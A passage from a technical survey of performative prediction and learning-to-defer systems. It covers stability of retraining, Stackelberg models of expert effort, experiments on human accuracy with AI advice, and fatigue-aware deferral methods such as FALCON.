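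Convexity is also necessary. In their second paper, Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss, bounded between 0 and 1, for which every mixture has a stability gap of at least ¼. A deferral system can behave similarly if its policies are all-or-nothing. Suppose a hospital can send its radiologist either all the chest scans or all the knee scans, which are equally common. The machine errs on 25% of each. The radiologist becomes careless with whichever kind she is sent and errs on 40% of it, though she would err on only 10% of the other. Either policy then has a total error of 32.5%, but the other policy would have had an error of 17.5% on the same answers. Any mixture of the two also has an error of 32.5%, and at least one of the single policies would have had an error of 25% or less on the pooled answers, so the stability gap is at least 7.5 points. A designer who always deploys the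 policy that looks better on past data will keep switching, and the error will stay at 32.5%.

### When a stable policy exists but is hard to find

If an expert's accuracy falls steeply but without a jump, a stable policy exists. If the policy has many parameters, however, it can be hard to find once the expert's reaction is even slightly stronger than the convergence threshold. Anagnostides and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable policy is then PPAD-complete.

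PPAD is a class of search problems for which a theorem guarantees that a solution exists but gives no efficient way to find it. A problem is complete for the class if an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for all the others. The best-known complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Most computer scientists doubt that complete problems can be solved efficiently in general.

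The proof recasts other hard problems as retraining problems. Take any continuous function T that turns each allowed model x into another allowed model. By a classical theorem, T leaves at least one model unchanged, but finding one can be very hard. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a population whose reaction makes the refitted model equal to (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is a small positive number. Retraining leaves a model unchanged exactly when T does, so any method for finding stable models would also find models that T leaves unchanged. A smaller λ brings the reaction closer to the threshold, but the designer must then find the stable model more precisely, because each refit moves the model only a fraction λ of the way to T(x). The difficulty therefore depends on both the strength of the reaction and the required accuracy. Very close to the threshold, an efficient method exists.

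Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computation. If a designer can learn about the population only by choosing a model and seeing the refit to the data it produces, the number of refits needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case, even for a fixed, rough accuracy. This applies to any strategy for choosing the next model, including plain retraining.

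These worst-case results concern reactions that the researchers built to be difficult, and a policy with many parameters need not be hard to stabilise. Suppose the expert's error rate is the same on every case and depends only on the deferral rate, rising smoothly with it. The designer can guess the expert's error rate, train the best policy for that guess, deploy it and compare the actual error rate with the guess. A higher guess leads to less deferral, which lowers the actual error rate, so the designer can halve the range of possible guesses each time, even if the policy is a network with millions of parameters. The hard cases need a reaction that depends on many features of the policy, such as an expert whose accuracy on each kind of scan depends on how many she gets of every other kind.

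A mixture of policies avoids this difficulty. With a convex loss, a designer can efficiently find an approximately stable mixture, however strongly people react. Averaging the mixture into a single stable policy can work up to the convergence threshold, but it fails for the expert with the breaking point. The average of 50% and a rate just above 50% is still above 50%, so she would be overloaded every day.

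### Reaching stability with few deployments

No-regret algorithms ignore the burden of trying each new policy on people. Farina and Perdomo's second paper, from September 2026, treats deployments as the scarce resource. They give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. To reach a stability gap of α, the earlier approach needs a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/α. The new method needs roughly p · log(1/α), where p is the number of parameters.

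The method narrows down the set of possible models with each deployment. The designer calculates the direction in which changing the model would raise the loss on the new data, discards all the models in that direction, and next deploys a model near the middle of the remaining region. Once that region is small enough, the designer stops deploying and uses the loss slopes recorded after each deployment to calculate how much weight each deployed model should have in the mixture, which requires no new data. The method needs about p/α² examples in total, or p/α if the loss is strongly convex.

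When the policy is a single deferral rate, the method amounts to bisection. For the expert with the breaking point, the designer deploys 50% and finds that deferring more looks better, then deploys 75% and finds that deferring less looks better. The next rates are 62.5%, 56.3%, 53.1%, 51.6% and 50.8%. A mixture with equal weights on 50% and 50.8% has a stability gap of 0.06 points. Fitting to all past data and drawing uniformly from every policy deployed would take about 570 rounds to reach a gap that small.

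No method can do much better in general. Farina and Perdomo show that, when the required accuracy is high, some problems need a number of deployments proportional to p · log(1/α), even if the designer can randomise. They construct problems in which each deployment reveals only the height and slope of an unknown convex function at one point, and a designer who finds a stable mixture has also found the function's minimum. Known lower bounds on the number of such observations needed to minimise a convex function therefore apply to deployments.

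The number of deployments doesn't measure how each one affects people. In six of the seven deployments above, the expert is past her breaking point and errs on 40% of her cases. Total error averages 25.5% over the seven, the same as in the cycle between 80% and 20%. If she needs a month to settle into each new workload, the search takes seven months, and she is overloaded for six of them.

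## Experts who choose their effort: best-response and Stackelberg models

So far the expert's error rate has been a given curve that rises with her load or jumps at a breaking point. Economists often explain such a curve by assuming that the expert decides how hard to work. A fraud analyst on a fixed salary gains little from spending a fifth minute on a doubtful purchase, and the extra minute takes effort. A designer who knows how she weighs that gain against the effort can predict her reaction to a new policy before trying it.

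Economists call the party who delegates work the principal and the party who does it the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which the agent makes the effort but the principal collects the reward and can't see how hard the agent worked. The agent therefore works less hard than she would on her own project, which economists call moral hazard.

### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move before choosing. In the version Podimata (2025) describes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a decision-maker commits to a rule, such as one for loan approvals, and announces it. Applicants then change their data in whatever way benefits them most. In a deferral system, the designer commits to a policy, and the expert sees the resulting caseload and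 chooses the effort that maximises her own payoff, which is her best response. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the designer anticipated her best response to every policy and chose the policy with the lowest resulting error.

Perdomo and colleagues show that for applicants and classifiers, the Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum. The leader judges each rule by its loss on the data that people produce when they best-respond to it, and this loss is the rule's performative risk. Best-response behavior is therefore one way to produce a response map. A data point for a deferral policy comes from drawing a case, working out the expert's effort under that policy, and drawing her answer with the accuracy that this effort gives.

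They also show that if the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a stable model whose loss exceeds the equilibrium's by at most 2L(L′ + Lε)ε/γ, where L and L′ limit how fast the loss changes with the data and with the model. For the tiring expert with k = 0.25, this bound is 1.25, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The actual gap was 0.9 points.

The stable policy corresponds to a different game. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) relates stable points to the Nash equilibria of a game in which both sides move at once, so neither considers how the other would react to a change. A designer who refits the policy to last month's log plays this way, because the refit treats the expert's accuracy as fixed.

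### A response map from a payoff

Suppose that in the running example the expert has an even chance of being right if she guesses, and that effort e on a case raises this chance to 0.5 + e. Even at her most careful she errs on one case in ten, so e can't exceed 0.4. She handles a share d of all cases, which makes her total effort t = d · e. This is also the number of correct answers she gives beyond what guessing would yield, as a share of all cases. She gains b for each of these extra correct answers, and her effort costs her (c/2)t². Her payoff is

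b · t − (c/2) · t²

It peaks where b = c · t, so she supplies a total effort of b/c however many cases the policy sends. Let b/c be 0.2. Spread over a share d of the cases, this comes to 0.2/d per case, and the limit of 0.4 binds when d is below 0.5. Her error rate is therefore

h(d) = 0.1 up to d = 0.5, and 0.5 − 0.2/d above it

If effort instead cost the expert (c/2)e² separately on each case, she would choose e = b/c on every case, and her accuracy would not depend on d. So a self-interested expert can still satisfy the fixed-expert assumption. Her accuracy responds to her load only if her cases compete for the same limited effort.

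The designer refits as before, to 1 − 2h.

| Deferral rate | Expert's error rate | Total error | Rate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 13% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 11.25% | 80% |
| 63.2% | 18.4% | 15% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 25% | 21% | 50% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The Stackelberg policy defers 50% of cases. Below that rate the expert has effort to spare, but above it she has none left, and the total error, 0.05 + d²/4, rises with the deferral rate d. If the designer sends her one more case, she can answer it only by giving less care to the others, so in effect a coin flip decides the additional case. At a deferral rate of 50%, the machine would have erred on that case only a quarter of the time.

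When the deployed rate d is above 50%, refitting gives a new rate of 0.4/d. Applying this formula twice gives back d, so retraining alternates between two rates forever. A designer who starts from the pilot deploys 80%, then 50%, then 80% again, with an average error of 16.1%. Starting at 60%, the rates alternate between 60% and 66.7%. The stable rate is 63.2%, the square root of 0.4, but full retraining never reaches it from any other rate.

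This agrees with the running example's convergence threshold, a slope of 0.5 in the expert's error rate. Here the slope is 0.2/d², which equals 0.5 at the stable rate. Changing b/c does not help if it stays below 0.32, because the slope at the new stable rate is still 0.5.

Half steps do converge. Each one replaces d with the average of d and 0.4/d, which is the Babylonian method for finding the square root of 0.4. From 80%, the rate goes to 65%, then 63.3%, then 63.2%. But the total error there is 15%, or 1,500 errors a day in 10,000 cases, compared with 1,125 under the Stackelberg policy.

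The designer has to keep the better policy even though a refit would raise the deferral rate again. Game theorists call the ability to do this commitment. In this example, commitment doesn't make the expert worse off, because her total effort and payoff are the same at every deferral rate from 50% upwards.

The designer can also change the expert's pay. Raising b by 60% lifts the expert's total effort to 0.32, enough for full care on 80% of all cases. The total error then falls to the 9% expected from the pilot, and the first retraining reaches the right rate, which then stays the same. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a firm wants more effort on each project than its worker chooses, even when the worker judges the AI's ability correctly. The firm also wants some effort at scales of AI use where such a worker has already stopped making any.

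### Published models of effort

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to let human accuracy depend on how many cases the machine takes. A planner has a fixed budget of human effort, averaging c units per case across the whole stream. If people get a share β of the cases, each of those receives c/β units, the same rule as 0.2/d. Let f(x, c/β) be the human error on case x with that much effort, and g(x) the machine's error. The planner ranks cases by f(x, c/β) − g(x) and gives the machine those at the top. It repeats this for many values of β, recomputing the human error each time, and keeps the best. If f is known, this search accounts for the reaction and does not stop at a stable policy.

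They tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone had one of 4%. Splitting the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Ordering the photographs by predicted error also isolated a group, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors.

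Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and the researchers simulated more effort by averaging more of these grades. Averaging independent grades reliably removes some errors. A single doctor who gets half as many photographs may spend twice as long on each, but she may also finish early. The expert whose burden of effort on each case doesn't depend on her other cases would finish early, and the gain from freeing her time would disappear.

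In the model of Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the human chooses. A firm must pick a project, and some projects suit the firm best while others suit its employee. An AI identifies the firm's favourite with probability q. The employee identifies her own favourite with probability e, which is her effort, at a cost g(e). If the AI has the final say, her search matters only when the AI fails, so she works up to the point where

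(1 − q) · b = g′(e)

with b her gain from her favourite project. A better AI therefore lowers her effort, and Athey and colleagues describe the danger as humans who "fall asleep at the wheel". If the employee has the final say, the left side becomes (1 − βq) · b, where β, at most 1, is the share of b that she still gets from the AI's choice. She then works at least as hard as before.

The firm can lose from buying a better AI. If g(e) = e²/2 and b = 1, the employee's effort under AI authority is 1 − q. If her favourite is worth 80% as much to the firm as the firm's own, the firm's expected payoff, as a share of the best possible, is q + 0.8(1 − q)². This is 0.80 without any AI and 0.69 with one that succeeds 37.5% of the time. The firm is better off with an AI than without one only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable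 AI than it could have. If the employee has the final say, the firm may even want an AI whose choices she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

This result applies to deferral systems in which the expert has to prepare in advance. The employee in the model chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI will succeed, like a driver who must stay alert in case a self-driving car hands back control. A radiologist in a deferral system, by contrast, usually opens an image knowing that the machine has already passed it on. If the employee could wait until the AI had failed, her effort would satisfy b = g′(e), which does not depend on the AI's quality.

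#### Effort when the machine shows its guess

Some deferral policies show the expert the machine's prediction, which gives her the option of copying it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models this choice. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working the case out herself costs λ in effort. She accepts the machine's answer whenever

P(machine right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the expert earns 10 cents for a right answer, loses 10 cents for a wrong one and values the effort at 2 cents. The last term is then 0.1, so she copies the machine unless she expects to beat its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

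In the running example, a policy defers 80% of cases to an expert who errs on 10% of the cases she works out. She copies the machine's answer on every deferred case where its error probability is below 20%. These are a fifth of all cases, and the designer deferred them because she would make fewer errors than the machine if she worked them out. The total error is 10%, when it would be 9% if she worked out every deferred case, and the designer pays her to return some of the machine's answers. The remedy in *When Thinking Pays Off* is a bonus for deciding independently. In this example, 2 cents per case would be enough.

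If people review all of a machine's output, a more accurate machine gives them less incentive to check it carefully. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the machine errs with probability p, and a worker who exerts effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). If the worker earns a fixed amount per correct answer, the expected gain from checking is proportional to p. When p falls from 10% to 1%, the employer must pay ten times as much per correct answer to get the same effort. Selective deferral limits this loss of incentive because the expert sees the cases on which the machine errs most.

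#### An experiment that measured effort

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) criticise work on learning to defer, including that of Raghu and colleagues, for ignoring how people's beliefs and effort change with the set of cases they receive. They estimate V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after the AI reports a probability x that the answer is "true", rather than specifying a payoff. Their central assumption is that V does not depend on the policy. Under this assumption, a person who sees "70%" is equally accurate whichever cases the AI kept, and whether the figure describes this one case or is an average over several.

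This assumption allows people to choose their effort. If they choose how hard to work after seeing x, and the policy affects their work only through x, then V already includes their best response, and the designer doesn't need to know the payoff they are maximizing.

First, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements as true or false. They could search the web, they earned 35 cents for every correct answer, and a lottery also rewarded accuracy. The language model GPT-4o supplied x. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when x was 50%. They were right on 62% of the statements for which x was 50%, but when x was below 33% or above 69% they were less accurate than if they had copied the model. The best policy therefore lets the model decide the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to people along with x.

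A second experiment tested five policies on new participants. Based on the first experiment, the best policy was predicted to reach an accuracy of 75.1%, and it reached 74.9%. The largest prediction error was 1.6 points, for a policy under which people judged everything without the model's help. Agarwal and colleagues also tried the method that assumes the message doesn't affect how accurately people judge a case. For statements the model rated as likely to be false, this method predicted that people would be right 61% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time.

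The reduced effort did little harm. Showing the model's assessments cut the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45. The estimated share of statements that people would have judged correctly using only their own information fell by just 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements the model rated as probably false. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by almost 40% and people given less precise advice were more accurate overall.

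Their experiment does not test the effect of workload, the channel that matters most in the running example. Every participant judged eight statements under each policy, whether the machine kept none of the statements or more than half. An expert with a fixed total effort would violate the assumption about V, since her accuracy at the same x falls as her caseload grows.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues reuse V to predict results for a better machine, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which is right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy sends people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%. It beats the machine alone by 0.4 points, down from 2.3, because deferring and automating are now about equally accurate for most of the deferred statements. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a 50% from the new model as they did to a 50% from the old one.

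### How exact is a best response?

Podimata notes that most of the literature on strategic behaviour towards classifiers assumes that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, when the decision is yes or no, this assumption implies that people cluster at the decision threshold, with an empty stretch just below it. If a bank lends to everyone with a credit score at or above a threshold, for example, a perfectly informed applicant below it either raises her score exactly to the threshold or leaves it alone, since a smaller rise would not get her the loan and a larger one would take more effort for no further benefit.

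Real data rarely have this shape. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but only because teachers nudged their students' marks upwards, and the jumps disappeared after a 2012 grading reform. In a field experiment in Kenya, people earned money if an app classified them as high earners. Even those who saw the app's formula changed their behaviour by widely varying amounts, and those who didn't see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

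The exact model is also fragile. A stable threshold exists if every applicant best-responds, but Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if any fraction of applicants, however small, never reacts, no stable threshold exists and retraining swings between two values. The strategic applicants have emptied the stretch just below the current threshold, so the bank can lower the threshold into that stretch and classify the other applicants better without changing its decisions about the strategic ones. The strategic applicants then adjust to the new threshold.

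The expert with a fixed total effort behaves differently. Suppose half of a team reacts as she does and the other half always errs on 10% of its cases. The refitted rate becomes 0.4 + 0.2/d, and retraining now converges, to 69%. Her response is gradual, and teammates who don't react weaken its effect. In the bank's case the response is sharp and leaves a gap, which people who don't react expose. A designer can't apply the result about applicants to experts without checking how sharply the experts respond.

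An expert with only two ways of working switches abruptly from one to the other as the deferral rate d changes. Suppose she either reads every alert in full and errs on 10%, or skims them all and errs on 40%. Compared with skimming, reading in full gains her 0.3 · b · d and requires extra effort worth (c/2)d², so she does it as long as d is at most 0.6 · b/c. With b/c = 5/6 the limit is 50%, and she is the expert with the breaking point for whom no stable policy existed. At exactly 50% she is indifferent between the two. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines the Stackelberg equilibrium by breaking such ties in the leader's favour, so the 11.25% error at the optimal rate depends on her reading in full when skimming would suit her equally well.

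Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose a noisy response, in which each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, and these errors smooth out the jumps in the aggregate response. They prove that if the aggregate response is smooth, a locally stable rule exists, meaning one that small adjustments based on its own data would leave in place. Such a rule still exists when the population also includes people who never react.

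Noise also creates a stable policy for the expert with two ways of working. If her limit varies from day to day, with every value between 10% and 90% equally likely, her average error rate rises steadily from 10% at a deferral rate of 10% to 40% at a rate of 90%. Deferring 50% is then stable, and retraining converges to it. If her limit varies only between 30% and 70%, a rate of 50% is still stable, but each refit leaves the deferral rate one and a half times as far from 50% as it was before. Retraining converges only if the limit varies over a range of more than 60 percentage points.

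Noise also changes the designer's best policy. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, among a broad class of plausible models of applicants, exact best responses lead to the strictest optimal threshold, which places the greatest burden on qualified people. For the expert with two ways of working, a designer who believes her limit is exactly 50% sends her 50% of cases and expects 11.25% errors. If the limit instead varies between 10% and 90%, this policy leads to 18.75% errors, and deferring 35% would have been best, at 17.3%.

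### Learning the payoff by playing

A designer rarely knows b and c, but if the fixed-effort model is right, one deployment is enough to work out their ratio. If the expert errs on 25% of cases at a deferral rate of 80%, her effort per case is 0.25 and her total effort is 0.2, so the designer can set the rate to 50% next. But an expert who tires, with an error rate of 0.1 + 0.1875d, also errs on 25% of cases at a rate of 80%. With her, the 50% policy gives an overall error rate of 15.9% instead of the predicted 11.25%, though this is still within 0.1 percentage points of the best available. Changing their pay would distinguish the two experts, because it should affect only the one who chooses her effort. In at least one experiment, bonuses left people's performance unchanged.

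Fitting a payoff to observed behaviour doesn't show that people maximise it. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, model people who choose among a few actions by weighing a known benefit against a private cost that varies from person to person. They estimate the distribution of costs from how often people choose each action under several deployed models. In their example, an employer announces a hiring threshold and workers decide whether to acquire a skill. As long as people choose an action more often when its relative benefit rises, some distribution of costs reproduces their choices exactly, even if the designer assumes the wrong benefit. The method is therefore a robust way to estimate a response map, but a good fit is only weak evidence that people are optimising.

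The usual measure of learning in these games is Stackelberg regret, which Podimata defines as the learner's loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule when people respond to that rule. Ordinary regret instead evaluates each fixed rule on the responses people actually gave. With the fixed-effort expert, a designer who always deploys the stable 63.2% has no ordinary regret but a Stackelberg regret of 3.75 points every round.

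A designer can be very slow to lower Stackelberg regret, even when the expert wants what the designer wants. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader who learns from scratch alongside a follower who knows everything, shares the leader's reward and always responds optimally. In the paper's hardest example, the leader proposes an action, and the follower either lets it stand or takes over and secures a decent fixed result. Nearly every bad proposal ends in that same result, so the leader can't tell which proposals were closer to the best one. Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise" and compare it to a self-driving car that learns nothing from reckless lane changes because human drivers keep swerving out of its way.

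In the worst case, the number of rounds the leader needs to reach an average regret of ε grows exponentially with the number n of unknown parameters, and is at least proportional to (1/ε)^((n−2)/2). With 20 parameters, halving the regret multiplies this minimum by 512, whereas the rounds needed would only quadruple if the leader controlled both moves. Seeing the follower's action doesn't help in that example, but it helps greatly in others. If the leader can tell what to do from the follower's move, it can imitate that move, and Zhao and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds then grows only like (log T)² instead of √T.

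These results assume a follower who responds only to the current round. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* gives some support for this assumption. If the leader holds one action fixed, any follower whose average regret shrinks to zero ends up best-responding, so an expert who learns from experience needn't calculate her best response. She may not have time to learn it, though, if the designer redeploys every month.

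An expert who looks ahead is harder to learn from. In the running example, each additional percentage point in her error rate lowers the next deferral rate by two points. A salaried analyst who knows this could let more errors through in the weeks before a refit to get a lighter load afterwards, and anyone reading the log would see only that she had become less accurate. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that a leader who knows both sides' payoffs can compute the equilibrium efficiently, but that learning it from best responses requires further assumptions. It cites results from 2024 showing that the leader may be unable even to approximate the equilibrium payoff if the follower is strategic or noisy.

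## Experts with memory: fatigue, practice and loss of skill

The response map P(m | x, π) depends only on the current policy, so it cannot represent tiredness, practice or skill that carries over from earlier policies. It would treat two analysts who each receive 80 alerts today as equally accurate, even if one has just returned from holiday and the other has cleared 400 alerts a day since the spring.

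How much an expert's memory matters depends on how long it lasts compared with the time between retrainings. If fatigue builds up during a shift and disappears overnight, the expert's performance under a given policy follows the same curve every day. A designer who retrains once a month sees the average of that curve, which an ordinary response map describes well enough. Skill that takes a year to build or lose is harder to model, because the expert's answers in each monthly log still depend partly on last year's policies.

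### A response map with a state

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the response map with a transition map. It takes the newly deployed model θₜ and the previous distribution of the data, Qₜ₋₁, and returns the next distribution:

Qₜ = Tr(Qₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In a deferral system, Q is the distribution of the expert's answers, and earlier policies affect her later answers through her current error rate. The original performative prediction framework is the special case in which Tr does not depend on Qₜ₋₁.

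When the expert has memory, a policy no longer determines a single data distribution, because the expert's answers also depend on how long the policy has been running and on what came before it. Brown and colleagues therefore call a distribution and a model a stable pair if the distribution stays the same while the model is in use and the model is the best fit to that distribution. For the tiring expert with k = 0.25, the stable pair is an error rate of 23.3% and a deferral rate of 53.3%.

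Their convergence theorem limits both influences on the data with one number, ε:

W₁(Tr(Q; θ), Tr(Q′; θ′)) ≤ ε · W₁(Q, Q′) + ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

They require ε to be below 1, since otherwise the data could keep alternating between two distributions under a policy that never changes. Retraining on the latest data then converges to a single stable pair if

ε · (1 + β/γ) < 1

Without memory, the condition was ε < γ/β. With memory, it can be written as ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β. A unit change in the model moves the data by up to ε in the first round, which causes a further movement of up to ε² in the next round, then ε³, and so on, for a total of up to ε/(1 − ε). The condition with memory is therefore the old condition with ε replaced by this bound on the total movement over all rounds.

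Brown and colleagues show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary. The outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction. Because the loss is the squared error, each retraining sets the prediction to the last outcome, so each change in the prediction is 2ε times the previous one. Retraining therefore converges only if ε is below ½, whereas without the memory term it would converge for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, a designer who measured only the first round's reaction would expect retraining to converge, but the predictions would grow without bound.

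Optimality also needs a new definition, because a policy's loss now changes while the policy is in force. Brown and colleagues use the long-run loss, which is the loss after the data have settled under a fixed policy. They prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of every optimal one, which is the earlier bound with ε/(1 − ε) in place of ε.

### Retraining faster than the expert adapts

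Memory can also make retraining more stable. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, people move only part of the way to their settled response in each round:

Qₜ = (1 − δ) · Qₜ₋₁ + δ · D(θₜ)

Here D is the memoryless response map and δ is the share of the gap that people close per round. Suppose the tiring expert with k = 0.6, for whom full retraining produced ever wider swings, closes half of the gap each month (δ = 0.5). She has settled at a deferral rate of 40%, where she errs on 34% of her cases. Monthly retraining then moves the rate to 32%, 36.8% and 36.3% in turn, close to the stable 36.4%.

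In general, each month multiplies the distance to the stable rate by 1 − δ(1 + 2k). The factor is the same when a designer moves only a share δ of the way to each refit, so an expert who adapts slowly damps the loop in the same way. If the designer waited for her to settle before each refit, the swings would again widen with each refit.

The theorem does not cover this case. In the running example β/γ = 2, so the theorem requires ε < 1/3, but ε must also be at least the carry-over 1 − δ, which is ½. As in the theorem without memory, the condition does not depend on the direction of the reaction.

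Brown and colleagues study a strategy called delayed repeated risk minimization, in which the designer waits until the data have nearly settled before refitting the model. Their bound for coming within a small distance α of the stable pair grows with the square of log(1/α) under this strategy, and with log(1/α) under immediate retraining.

They also simulated a bank with three groups of loan applicants, who reacted respectively to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Retraining immediately always settled in fewer rounds, but at the two weaker of the three reaction strengths, waiting three rounds between retrainings required fewer of them. The same choice between fewer rounds and fewer retrainings arises with a team of analysts who take different lengths of time to get used to a new caseload. If each change of policy is a burden on them, waiting may be better, provided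 that their settled reaction is weak enough for retraining to converge.

Comparing policies by their long-run loss assumes that each policy stays fixed forever. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system may choose a different action at every step. Varying a deferral system's choices within a shift makes sense because the expert is fresher at some times than others.

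### FALCON: planning around fatigue

Zhang and colleagues call their system for such planning FALCON, short for Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation. Its simulated expert warms up and then tires. Let n be the number of cases she has received so far in the session. Her accuracy is

w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) · (n/a)² while n is at most a, and

w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + exp(s · (n − b))) afterwards.

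The expert starts at w₀, reaches her peak w₁ after *a* deferred cases and then declines towards w₂. The decline is half complete after *b* deferred cases, and *s* sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, she would start at 90%, peak at 100% after ten deferred cases, and fall to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. Cases that the machine handles do not tire her. She doesn't recover during a session, but she returns to w₀ at the start of the next one.

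FALCON treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and affects the next state. Here the state is the current case together with n, the action is to let the machine or the expert answer, and the reward is one for a correct answer. Choosing the expert raises n by one, so each deferral affects her accuracy on every later case. The constraint keeps the share of deferred cases within limits. For example, Zhang and colleagues require a deferral rate between 55% and 65% so that the machine keeps about 40% of the cases.

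A reinforcement learning method called PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy by trial and error. PPO improves the policy in small steps, and the Lagrangian part adds two penalties. One grows when the policy defers too often, and the other grows when it defers too rarely. Each training session uses a new expert, with the parameters of her curve drawn at random from set ranges. The policy therefore learns to work with many kinds of fatigue and needs no measurements of the particular expert it will be used with.

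The tests used four image collections, covering everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and photographs sorted by emotion. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every split of the work, from all human to all machine. FALCON beat the best of four existing methods by 3.0 points on the everyday objects and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others. The other methods were also trained on answers from experts who tired, but their rejectors did not account for the expert's workload.

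FALCON's lead was larger when the expert's fatigue was stronger. On the everyday objects, with every method trained and tested on the same fatigue curve, it led by 0.8 points when the expert stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, by 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and by 5.0 points when the expert fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. Giving an ordinary deferral system a memory of the session, but no planning, improved results when the machine kept most cases and worsened them when the expert received most.

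All of these experts were simulated. Zhang and colleagues based a more realistic fatigue curve on a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best with a simulated expert who followed this curve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats every case as equally tiring and equally hard for the expert. A real radiologist may spend as much effort on one ambiguous scan as on ten clear ones.

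### Following the expert's recent record

FALCON requires knowing what causes the fatigue. Mou and colleagues avoid this requirement by giving the rejector feedback on the expert's results. Their rejector is a recurrent network, which updates an internal summary after every case. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert was right the last time the system consulted her. They compared it with an ordinary deferral system and with a simpler version that learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

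In the main experiment, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three online workers, compressed to 50 steps. Each worker had labelled 200 small photographs. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a temporary lapse, and annotator 54 improved, declined and partly recovered. The table gives the combined accuracy of machine and expert.

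| Expert's curve | Ordinary system | Recurrent rejector | Recurrent rejector without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The last column shows what happens when the expert's results are withheld from the network. Accuracy barely drops, so most of the gain comes from a schedule the network learned in training, such as deferring less after step 30 to an expert whose accuracy always falls at that point. The simpler version with one rule per position did about as well. The expert's results help more when she departs from her usual curve. When annotator 454's accuracy fell by a further 15 points for five steps, seeing her results added 0.58 points to the system's accuracy, compared with 0.37 normally.

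Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' actual answers. The gains over the ordinary system were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to those in the simulation. With only 200 answers per worker, the smallest gain could be due to chance. The workers gave their answers in a fixed order before any rejector existed, so the replay can't show how a person reacts to a policy.

On chest X-rays, the score was the chance that the system ranks a scan with a given finding above one without it. It rose from 0.792 to 0.836 with an expert whose accuracy varied over a working week. The researchers based the pattern of variation on a study of radiology residents' reports but exaggerated its size, because realistic variation would not have changed the deferral decisions. The experiment therefore tests how well the system tracks changes in an expert's accuracy, and its result is weak evidence of the gain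 a hospital could expect.

FALCON models a decline in expert performance that the deferral policy causes, while the recurrent rejector tracks a decline whatever its cause. One of Mou and colleagues' experts for classifying abusive tweets follows the FALCON curve, but as a function of position in the sequence instead of the number of deferred cases. Deferring less would therefore reduce fatigue in FALCON's expert but not in this one.

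Mou and colleagues' optimal rule is the usual deferral rule with the expert's current accuracy in it. If the policy tires her, the rule therefore targets a stable policy and leaves out the harm that a deferral does to her later answers. FALCON's training counts that harm because it adds up the rewards of the whole session.

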